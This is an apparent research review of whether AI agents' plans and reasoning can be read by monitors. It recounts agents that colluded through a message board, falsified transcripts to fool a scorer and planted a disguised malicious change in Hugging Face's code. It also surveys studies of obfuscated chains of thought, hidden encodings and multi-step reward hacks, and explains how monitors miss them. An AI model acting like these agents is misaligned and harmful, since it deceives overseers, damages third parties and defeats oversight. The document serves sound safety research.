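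Even an alert might not have been enough. On June 27, staff followed one up, discovered that the agents were using the package store as a message board, and let the run continue. An internal team had already noticed similar activity in May. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance when they dealt with the early July break-in. They closed the security holes they had found and restarted the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first understood the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

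A legible plan can therefore go unread, or be read in part by people who don't understand it or don't tell the person who could stop it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have addressed the failure of June 27 more directly than clearer reasoning from the agents would have.

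On July 8, the agents' reasoning would have shown a careful reader that they were cheating and communicating without permission, but they had not yet decided to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents that joined the attack later had no clear idea how it would help them. They hoped to find something useful and share it. A monitor could have predicted further rule-breaking from this reasoning, but probably not the victim.

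### Falsified records

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained records that agents had falsified. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. At least 20% of the agents clearly expressed interest in tampering, and looser criteria gave estimates of about 50%.

Whenever agents explained why they wanted to tamper with their records, their aim was to convince the automated scorer, not a person, that they had obtained their flags legitimately. They showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too.

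The falsified records were preparation for deception, but the agents meant them for a check that OpenAI did not run, and nobody has shown that they misled anyone. A few actions aimed at Hugging Face are clearer evidence of deception. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a temporary diagnostic. Like the billing agent's file name "backup-before-migration", this label suggested a false purpose, so readers can recognise it as deceptive without a formal test for false signals.

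The two reports appear to disagree about the effect of the tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI gave them transcripts that agents had altered. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts. Otherwise, a legibility score that OpenAI calculated from its logs could be wrong because an agent had altered them.

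The 7% figure is also more likely to be too low than too high. More extensive falsification would have been harder to detect, and the investigators' first search for deception had missed even the simple cases. They also could not rerun the main model to test, for example, how it behaved when it believed nobody would check its records, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could no longer use it either. It will therefore be hard to establish how much of the tampering depended on the agents' false belief about the scorer.

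### What the investigators could read

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens each, so Wijk and colleagues could read only a small part of them. They delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not highlight the most important findings.

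The analysis agents also made mistakes that took some time to find. One missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. When one summarised the disguised change to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. Another suggested that the behaviour was less concerning because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

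GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that carried out the attack. The investigators noticed no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have caught a lie. Because they relied on it to conclude that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, that conclusion is less certain than the finding that agents admitted they were out of scope, which many direct quotations support.

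The data were incomplete as well. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI checked this set and found that it contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. It provided a much fuller set for the third visit, and the investigators discovered the falsified records only then. They could link 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to an agent in the transcripts, but many transcripts had gaps, so they estimate that they had slightly over 90% of these agents' activity on the board. The agents also communicated through other channels and exchanged thousands of files that the investigators never opened.

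OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions that the investigation would cover. It could redact non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the published excerpts are paraphrases. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

A monitor working during the attack would have had an easier task in one respect, because a single frank sentence could have been enough to raise an alarm. But reconstructing the whole plan in time would have been much harder. The agents gained extensive control over several of Hugging Face's computing clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on one of its servers. The reading aids for long coding runs might have helped with a single transcript, but the reader also had to work out how hundreds of transcripts fitted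 together.

### Measuring the plan of a group

If evaluators had scored the legibility of each of the 700 attacking agents separately, many might have scored well, because an observer who read an agent's reasoning could quickly tell that it wanted to get into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. But the same observer might not have known that hundreds of other agents were doing the same, who was organising them, or what another agent would do with the results. The average score could therefore have been high even if observers had almost no idea what the group would do next.

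Scoring each agent's run separately can also miss the event that changes an agent's plan. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that it should not do real harm outside the test, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. This instruction came from a different run, so an observer who saw only the first agent's run up to the pause might have expected it to stop.

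The problem could be worse with less frank agents. If three agents shared the billing agent's work, one could copy the customer file, another could create a link to the copy, and the third could send the link to an address on a list. Each could explain its own reasons fully and honestly without mentioning a leak, because only the agent that divided up the work would know about it.

A monitor could deal with this by combining weak evidence from several runs. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that a group is planning a leak, then detects a step in one run that is three times as likely with such a plan as without one. The probability rises to about 3%. If it finds one such step in each of eight runs, and the runs are independent, the odds rise from 1/99 to 3⁸/99, a probability of about 98.5%.

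Copies of the same model are not independent. If they share a habit of creating download links, eight links are little better evidence than one. A measure for groups of agents therefore has to distinguish shared habits from plans the agents communicated to each other. This requires a record of which agent wrote each message, which agents read it and what they did next.

Wijk and colleagues built a partial record of this kind. For each section of a transcript, a model picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. The researchers matched the two lists across agents, and the model rated from 1 to 5 how much each message had changed what its reader did. When they squared these ratings to give more weight to influential messages, a small share of the messages accounted for much of the total. A person with little time could read those first.

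To measure legibility from such a record, evaluators would need to redefine the prefix as everything all the agents had done by a certain time, such as midnight on July 9. They could then ask an observer, for each of several such times, what the group was trying to do and what would happen next. Evaluators would need accurate times for every action, which OpenAI's transcripts did not contain. The investigators estimated the times, usually to within a few minutes, but they were about nine hours off in one test where there was little information nearby.

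The evaluators would also need to know the right answer, and a real group may not have a single plan. An analysis agent sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work, but the classifier was so poor at separating attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer that the investigators merged the two. Some agents ignored requests to pause, and one found that another had overwritten its work. On July 9, the correct answer to "Are they planning to attack Hugging Face?" was probably "Not yet", so an observer who confidently said yes would have been describing a plan that did not yet exist.

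Controlled experiments could avoid this difficulty. Evaluators could give one simulated agent a known goal and have it divide the work among agents that did not know the goal. Some observers would see a single run, others all the runs, and others all the runs with each message linked to its writer and readers. If only the last group could identify the goal before the final step, the plan would be legible only to someone who could follow the communication between the agents. Some trials should use agents with no shared plan, so that observers would lose points for reporting a plan where the agents only had habits in common.

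## Reasoning that a weaker model can follow

A company that runs thousands of agents will probably monitor them with a smaller, cheaper model than the agents use. Even if an agent writes out its reasoning honestly, the monitor may lose track wherever the agent skips a step that a stronger reader could fill in. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, test for this by giving a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning and asking it to finish the task. They call the benefit to the weaker model transfer utility.

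### Continuing from part of the reasoning

The strong model first solves a problem. The weaker model then receives the problem with the first three sentences of the strong model's chain of thought, then with the first six, and so on to the end. Each time, it continues the text and gives an answer.

The first-order score is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these prefixes. The robot arm's legibility score is also an average over prefixes, but gives extra weight to early ones and measures whether the observer can infer a goal. The second-order score measures how evenly the first correct answers are spread through the chains of thought. The researchers record how far through each chain the weaker model first answered correctly, calculate the entropy of these positions, and divide it by the highest possible value, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

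Suppose three strong models each solve five problems. A weaker model sees 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each chain of thought, and once it gets a problem right, it keeps getting it right as it sees more.

| Strong model | Where the weaker model first succeeds | First-order score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer immediately | 20% on all five problems | 1.00 | 0 |
| Varies between problems | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% | 0.60 | 1 |
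| Leaves a crucial step to the end | 100% on all five problems | 0.20 | 0 |

The second-order score is meant to detect models that get a perfect first-order score without explaining anything, but it measures the spread across problems, not within one chain of thought. A model that stated each answer at a random point, with no explanation, could therefore get the scores in the middle row.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. The problems came from the datasets MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LSAT (logic puzzles from law school admissions tests). The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which have 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters. The scores cover only problems that every strong model had solved, to keep difficulty equal.

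The correlation between a strong model's accuracy and its first-order score was −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first on accuracy but 11th on the first-order score, and OpenReasoning-32B ranked eighth on accuracy but second on the first-order score. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third on accuracy, ranked first and third on the first-order score. The published ranks for the 12 models give a correlation of about −0.17, so the −0.39 figure presumably comes from treating individual chains of thought or datasets separately. These results are weak evidence that more capable models are generally harder to follow.

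Longer chains of thought tended to score higher (correlation 0.68), but adjusting for length hardly changed the relationship between scores and accuracy. The researchers also checked for leaked answers by discarding every prefix in which the correct answer had already appeared. The new rankings agreed well with the originals (average correlation 0.84). Changing the weaker model also made little difference.

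### Does the score predict successful monitoring?

A model that can continue some reasoning may still be unable to spot a mistake in it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore asked the weaker models to judge whether whole chains of thought were correct. Some of the incorrect ones contained the strong models' own errors. In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted a subtle error that changed the answer. These are the correlations between the strong models' first-order scores and Phi-3-Mini's F1 score as a monitor:

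| Dataset | Inserted errors | Inserted, adjusted for length | Natural errors | Natural, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| LSAT | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.71 | −0.44 |

Of the adjusted figures, only the 0.75 is statistically significant. On LSAT problems with inserted errors, higher transfer utility correlated with fewer false alarms but not with more detected errors. On GPQA, the monitors did little better than chance, probably because they didn't know enough science to check the facts. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance on mathematics with inserted errors, and its F1 score was lower for models with higher transfer utility. Transfer utility therefore seems useful mainly when the monitor can check the steps itself.

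Transfer utility also doesn't measure whether a monitor understands a plan's purpose. The billing agent's notes could have high transfer utility because they help a weaker model complete the leak, even if they omit that the recipient is an outsider.

### What an AI judge counts as readable

Having a model rate the text takes fewer resources. Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer). A complete solution in a language other than the user's would get 0 for legibility but could get 4 for coverage. The judge rated only correct answers to hard problems, because confused reasoning that led to a wrong answer would reflect the model's ability more than its openness.

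Obvious damage lowered the scores as intended. Encoding the text reduced legibility, and removing important steps reduced coverage. But all five models tested averaged above 95% of the maximum on both scores, which leaves little room to distinguish them. GPT-OSS-120B got 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, despite ranking 11th on first-order transfer utility.

These results are compatible because the problems were partly different and the judge was asked to imagine a reader with the user's expertise. A chemist might easily fill in a step that Phi-3-Mini could not. The judge's scores are therefore better for detecting a sudden collapse in readability than for predicting whether a particular small monitor can follow the reasoning.

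### Unintelligible reasoning

Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote text that was very hard to understand. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, reran Jose's code with R1 hosted by a different company. The average illegibility score given by GPT-4o fell from 4.3 to 2.3. None of the new responses scored 7 or higher, compared with 20% of Jose's.

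R1 also gave fewer wrong answers with the new host, 29% instead of 40%, so the original host had probably run the model incorrectly. Jose found this convincing and accepted that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but argued that illegible reasoning might still be of some use to a model. Evaluators who find gibberish should first check that the model is performing as well as usual.

Some models do write strangely, though. A comment on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." The commenter thinks o3 drifted into this style because nothing in its training encouraged it to keep writing like a person. If so, developers might prevent this by rewarding readable text.

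### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to check each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

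The researchers then trained two models against each other. The prover wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimated whether each one was correct. They instructed the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it had to write a solution that the verifier would accept, but the solution was supposed to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. In each round, they first trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against the new verifier.

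The prover's reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with its batch average. For a solution that scores 0.8 above average, the prover gets +0.8 if the solution suits its role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −0.8 if it doesn't. Any solution with a below-average score gets −1. A helpful prover can therefore lose more for a correct but unconvincing solution (−1) than for a convincing mistake (−0.8). Training went less well with a version that put correctness first, possibly because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier could recognise those instead of finding errors.

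Ideally, the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and no sneaky prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this ideal corresponds to an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function, so it doesn't guarantee that real models will reach the ideal.

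Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to find, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

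The benefit depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation, but became unstable with a ten-thousandth. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but not very legible. The experiment used only one dataset, whose problems are easy and have known answers, so developers can't assume that the same sizes would work for long agent tasks.

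Kirchner and colleagues also separate legibility from explanation. A person can check a good proof without knowing how its author found it. Checking the proof is enough if the person wants to know whether the answer is right, but a reviewer of the billing agent needs to know why the agent created the download link.

### When reasoning can help a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much a monitor could gain from reading a model's reasoning. They call the prompt X, the chain of thought Z, the output O and the property to monitor Y. The conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X) measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about O for someone who already knows X. It has two parts:

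I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

Only the information about Y helps the monitor. Suppose the billing agent is equally likely to choose either of two filenames, and equally likely to send the file to an employee or an outsider. Reasoning that mentions only the filename and reasoning that mentions only the recipient each give the monitor one bit of information about the output, but only the second gives it any information about the recipient, which is what it needs to know. Information about the output is therefore necessary for successful monitoring but not sufficient.

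Reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can raise even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)), where I(Y; Z | X) is the information, in nats, that the reasoning Z adds about the property Y beyond what the prompt X provides (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the reasoning adds only 0.02 nats, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. If it adds a full bit, the limit is above 100 points and doesn't constrain the gain.

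Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. The first is the information gap, where a monitor misinterprets what the reasoning implies about the output. For example, it might miss that "the usual place" means an external address. The second is elicitation error, where the monitor correctly predicts what the agent will do but misjudges whether the output has the property, perhaps because it lacks the information that the address belongs to an outsider. The small monitors' failure on GPQA looks like elicitation error, because they could read the answers but not judge them.

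A monitor that uses the same model as the agent has no information gap. This fits the Hugging Face attack, in which agents quickly understood each other's labels while people struggled to. But such a monitor can still make elicitation errors, and it might not report what it understands if it shares the agent's harmful tendencies.

### Training for correct answers

Developers often use reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers and proper formatting. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured what this does to monitorability in two small models, using mostly hint tests and the same score as OpenAI. They trained the models on different kinds of tasks, including instruction following, in which an answer has to obey stated constraints. These are average gains across both models:

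| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds of task | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The difference between early and late training is partly due to how it is measured. The first column uses the best result from the first 300 steps, which may include some luck, and the second shows only improvement beyond that peak.

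Adding a final stage of instruction-following training raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 in the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the smaller one. However, models with this stage trained for 1,200 steps in total, compared with 800 for those without it. Monitorability did not reliably improve with ability, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions.

Xiong and colleagues link the gains to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the reasoning. This makes the gains less encouraging for plan legibility. In a hint test, the hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt may be more likely to mention it. But an agent's reason for creating a download link may not be in its prompt, so attending more to the prompt may not make the agent more likely to state that reason.

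Rewarding only the result can also make reasoning less informative. Anwar and colleagues trained models on tasks with loopholes. In one task, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a maths problem. Although training neither rewarded nor penalised the model's reasoning, the model learned to write what looked like a genuine attempt, with correct intermediate steps, and then submit a negative number.

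### Penalising bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor finds a bad intention in its reasoning can backfire. The model may continue such cheating and learn to leave the evidence out of its reasoning. Because the penalty depends on what the monitor detects, the model can avoid it as effectively by hiding the cheating as by stopping.

OpenAI proposed penalising only bad outputs, using a monitor that never sees the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can still produce obfuscated reasoning in two ways. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may also make its reasoning look safe. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper's two mitigations reduce these effects.

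Even training on style can reduce monitorability. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), models trained to write mathematical reasoning in the voices of different personas became less monitorable, although they were not taught to hide anything. Their reasoning remained more monitorable in longer agent runs, and prompting them to be transparent restored some of the lost monitorability in other settings.

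Anwar and colleagues also rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor judged to be honest, which made the monitor less accurate in all three of their main experiments. They then had GPT-5.4-mini rate the finished models' reasoning with the method of Emmons and colleagues, which gives two scores from 0 to 4. These are the results for coding and mathematics. The last row adds a reward for informative reasoning, which they developed to counteract the problem.

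| What the reward included | Coding: coverage | Coding: legibility | Mathematics: coverage | Mathematics: legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the task's checks | 0.81 | 4.00 | 2.13 | 3.97 |
| Also satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 4.00 | 3.27 | 3.95 |
| Also informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.99 | 3.33 | 3.95 |

The legibility scores stayed almost perfect even after the models had learned to mislead the monitor. Coverage rose when the models trained to satisfy the monitor, so a developer who looked only at these two ratings would have concluded that the training had made the reasoning more open.

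### Rewarding informative reasoning

The informativeness reward is calculated from probabilities, not from anyone's opinion of the text. For each problem, the model makes 16 attempts. The reward compares how probable an output is given its own reasoning with how probable it is, on average, given the reasoning from all 16 attempts. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward before adjustments is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the output is equally probable given the reasoning from any of the attempts, the reward is zero.

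Adding this reward kept the monitors accurate. The coding model gradually stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and a third model, which translated mathematical statements into a formal language, cheated much less. The method needs no labels showing which attempts were dishonest.

A model might increase the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. This wouldn't help if every attempt reached the same answer, because each attempt's reasoning would predict it equally well. To see whether a model would try anyway, the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. The measured information rose by about a quarter, though the researchers consider this effect too small to matter. The judged coverage fell slightly. A judge found clear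 signs of deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases.

Private codes are a more serious problem, because the reward measures what the model itself can infer from its reasoning. In another experiment, a small model had to solve simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the informativeness reward, it mostly left out steps, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. With the reward, results varied widely across five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three, it combined omitted steps with mistakes that it then ignored. In the fifth, where the monitor was prepared for missing steps, it developed strongly encoded reasoning but failed at the task. A more capable model might encode its reasoning this way and still succeed.

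A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), tries to discourage such codes by penalising changes to the outputs that follow from a given chain of thought. It also concentrates the reward on the least informative reasoning. The researchers started with a coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating and to hide this from a monitor.

| Training | Cheated | Real solutions | Cheating detected | False alarms |
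|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Informativeness reward | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The informativeness reward reduced undetected cheating from about 85% of all runs to about 17%. Most of this reduction came from the model cheating less, and the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Length can't explain the improvement in detection, since the model rewarded for longer reasoning wrote about as much.

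The results were better for a model that had learned from invented documents to deny product defects to customers without revealing this in its reasoning. After training, it denied defects in 25% of the relevant cases instead of 56%, and the monitor caught 93% of its denials instead of 40%. The researchers don't yet know whether these gains survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade monitoring.

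### When rewarding readability is safe

A reward for readability is safest when readers can check the text without trusting the model that wrote it. The prover-verifier game nearly met this condition, because the researchers knew the right answers and trained the verifier on deliberate attempts to fool it. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, a pilot study showed no significant improvement in how well people judged its solutions.

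An agent's account of its purpose is much harder to check. A reviewer can confirm that the billing agent created a download link but not that it intended the link for the billing firm. If a judge rewarded clear explanations, the agent could earn the reward by writing a clear but false story about a backup. Its readability score would then rise even though it had gone from being strategically opaque to being deceptive.

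Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and having a second turn its reasoning into a readable solution. The first model then doesn't have to make its reasoning readable, which may also avoid some of the loss in accuracy. For an agent, though, reviewers would still need the original reasoning, because the second model could produce a convincing justification that omits the real reason for an action.

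The informativeness reward avoids the judge, but it favours reasoning that predicts what the model will do, whether or not the reasoning explains why. "Send the link to this address" could earn as much reward as "send the link to the outsider who wants the records". Anwar and colleagues also expect the method to need increasing amounts of computation for agents that take many steps, because it compares alternative continuations of each run.

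Whichever reward they use, developers should test the trained model on tasks where they know what it did, with monitors and human readers not used in training. In the mathematics experiment, the model that had learned to fool its monitor scored 3.27 for coverage, close to the more honest model's 3.33. Checking the monitor's verdicts against the actual answers revealed the difference between the two models.

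## Training that rewards only steps an overseer approves

Rewards for readable reasoning are meant to change what an agent writes about its plans. Developers can also limit which plans an agent learns in training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to do this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is short-sighted, and an overseer (a person, model or program that provides the reward) looks ahead.

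The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own. Developers usually change the reward after they notice a hack, but that stops working once agents find plans that nobody understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so an incomprehensible move that wins is a good move. But if the reward is flawed, an incomprehensible plan could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

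### A hidden plan in two steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with everything that follows it. MONA credits it only with its immediate result and the overseer's judgement of its future usefulness. In situation sᵢ, each method trains the agent to choose the action aᵢ that maximises a different quantity:

| Training | Quantity to maximise at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over all later steps j |
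| MONA | r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

Here r is the reward, E is the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The reward for the immediate result is r_I, and the overseer's approval is r_A.

Suppose a company trains the billing agent to convert customer records. In the first step the agent arranges the records, and in the second it converts them and an automatic checker scores the result. The checker stops reading at the first closed account, a flaw that nobody, including the overseer, has noticed. Closed accounts are normally at the end of the file. If the agent moves one to the top, the checker reads nothing, finds no errors and gives full marks, even if the agent submits the records unconverted. The overseer sees no point in moving the account, so it gives that step a slightly lower score.

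| First step | Reward for first step | Best reward in second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the order alone | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Move a closed account to the top | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

With γ = 1, the agent learns to move the account under ordinary training, because 1.4 is more than 1.2, but learns to leave the order alone under MONA, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. MONA never counts the later reward of 1.0 towards the first step, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack to prevent it. But if a closed account were already at the top, the hack would need only one step, and MONA would reward the agent for submitting unconverted records.

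Rewarding individual steps is not enough to get this protection. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, supervising and crediting individual steps has become the central technical problem in training such agents. Developers mostly want rewards for individual steps because a single reward at the end gives little guidance. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), for example, adds a judge's score for each step to the reward for the final outcome. The outcome still affects the reward for every step, so an early step that sets up a later exploit can be rewarded.

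### Writing the tests and then the code

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments they had designed to allow multi-step hacks. Both methods used the same rewards in each main comparison, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but had no instruction to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers kept separate, better tests to measure the code's real quality.

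After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting this arrangement. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward that the developers could see, but the MONA agents wrote better code according to the separate tests.

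In *43*, a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why MONA had not also produced easy tests, since an easy test can be perfectly correct. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably rated more thorough tests slightly higher, and that the agent did not initially tend to write trivial ones. The researchers did not try a version that rewarded correctness alone. In the billing example, this would be like giving both first steps 0.5. MONA would then neither encourage nor discourage the hack, and the result would depend on the agent's existing habits.

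Those habits were also unusual in this experiment. Gemini was already so good at such problems that, to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably affected what Gemini learned in subtle ways.

### Loan decisions passed through a summary

In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers generated the applications so that the applicant's nationality, Welsh or English, always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it in the summary.

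A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agents got close to this limit. The ordinary agents exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in their summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

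The ordinary agents had hidden the applicants' nationality in the tone of their summaries. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the summary described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as "very low". The summary for an otherwise identical English applicant included the warning, "This extremely low margin needs careful consideration." Without comparing the two summaries, a reader would have had no reason to suspect that nationality mattered.

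At first this hack needed little coordination between the steps, because a negative summary also led an untrained model to reject the loan when the researchers gave it the summaries. As training continued, the agent's decisions increasingly outperformed the untrained model's, which suggests that the agent was learning to interpret its own signals.

The monitor probably did not cause the secrecy. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so that agents earned more for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agents still hid it. The researchers suspect Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can teach a hidden code, but weak evidence that monitoring causes agents to develop one.

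### The camera and the boxes

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the camera ends the run when it detects this. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

To simulate an overseer's approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how valuable each position would be to an agent that did the job as intended. They then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which training counts rewards. The agent pushed in a single box when the horizon was 1, which is MONA, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was longer.

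With random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Even with large errors, some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. The range of safe horizons was wider when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. Developers could not easily use this result to choose a horizon, because they would not know how complicated an undiscovered hack was.

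The paper also describes an auction game in which the researchers expected ordinary training to teach agents to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent. The positive results therefore come from three simple environments, and in two of them the agent takes only two steps.

### Approval that comes from data

Approval has to reflect how good a step seems in advance, not how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues showed why in the loan environment. They had an untrained model make the loan decision from each summary and used the outcome as the summary's approval. The agent trained with MONA then learned to put the applicant's nationality back into the summary's tone, because this improved the untrained model's decisions.

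For large-scale training, a developer would probably need a model to predict an overseer's approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a simple version of this in the camera environment. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of the hack, and the difference between the two served as the approval signal.

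| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the job as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data that the original researchers released. Heath reran the simpler, tabular version of the experiment but not these full training runs, so the figures are not an independent replication.

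Learned approval prevented hacking in this test, but the agent failed at the task nearly nine times out of ten. An agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two. Heath acknowledges this and warns that longer training could produce either a competent agent or a hacking one. Most settings had only one run.

The second classifier also needs training examples of hacking, which makes the test easier than the situation MONA is meant for, where the overseer cannot recognise the hack. A harder test would train the approval model only on judgements from people who had not discovered the camera trick.

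### Why a foreseeable benefit does not make a plan legible

MONA removes the incentive to learn steps whose only benefit is one the overseer can't foresee. This usefully restricts plans but doesn't necessarily make them legible. An overseer could approve all five of the billing agent's original steps without knowing which plan they served, because approval, like explicability, only requires each step to make sense.

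A plan's goal can also be legible when its steps are not. Everyone watching AlphaGo knew that its goal was to win, but they could not see how Move 37 would help, so training with MONA would probably not have taught the move.

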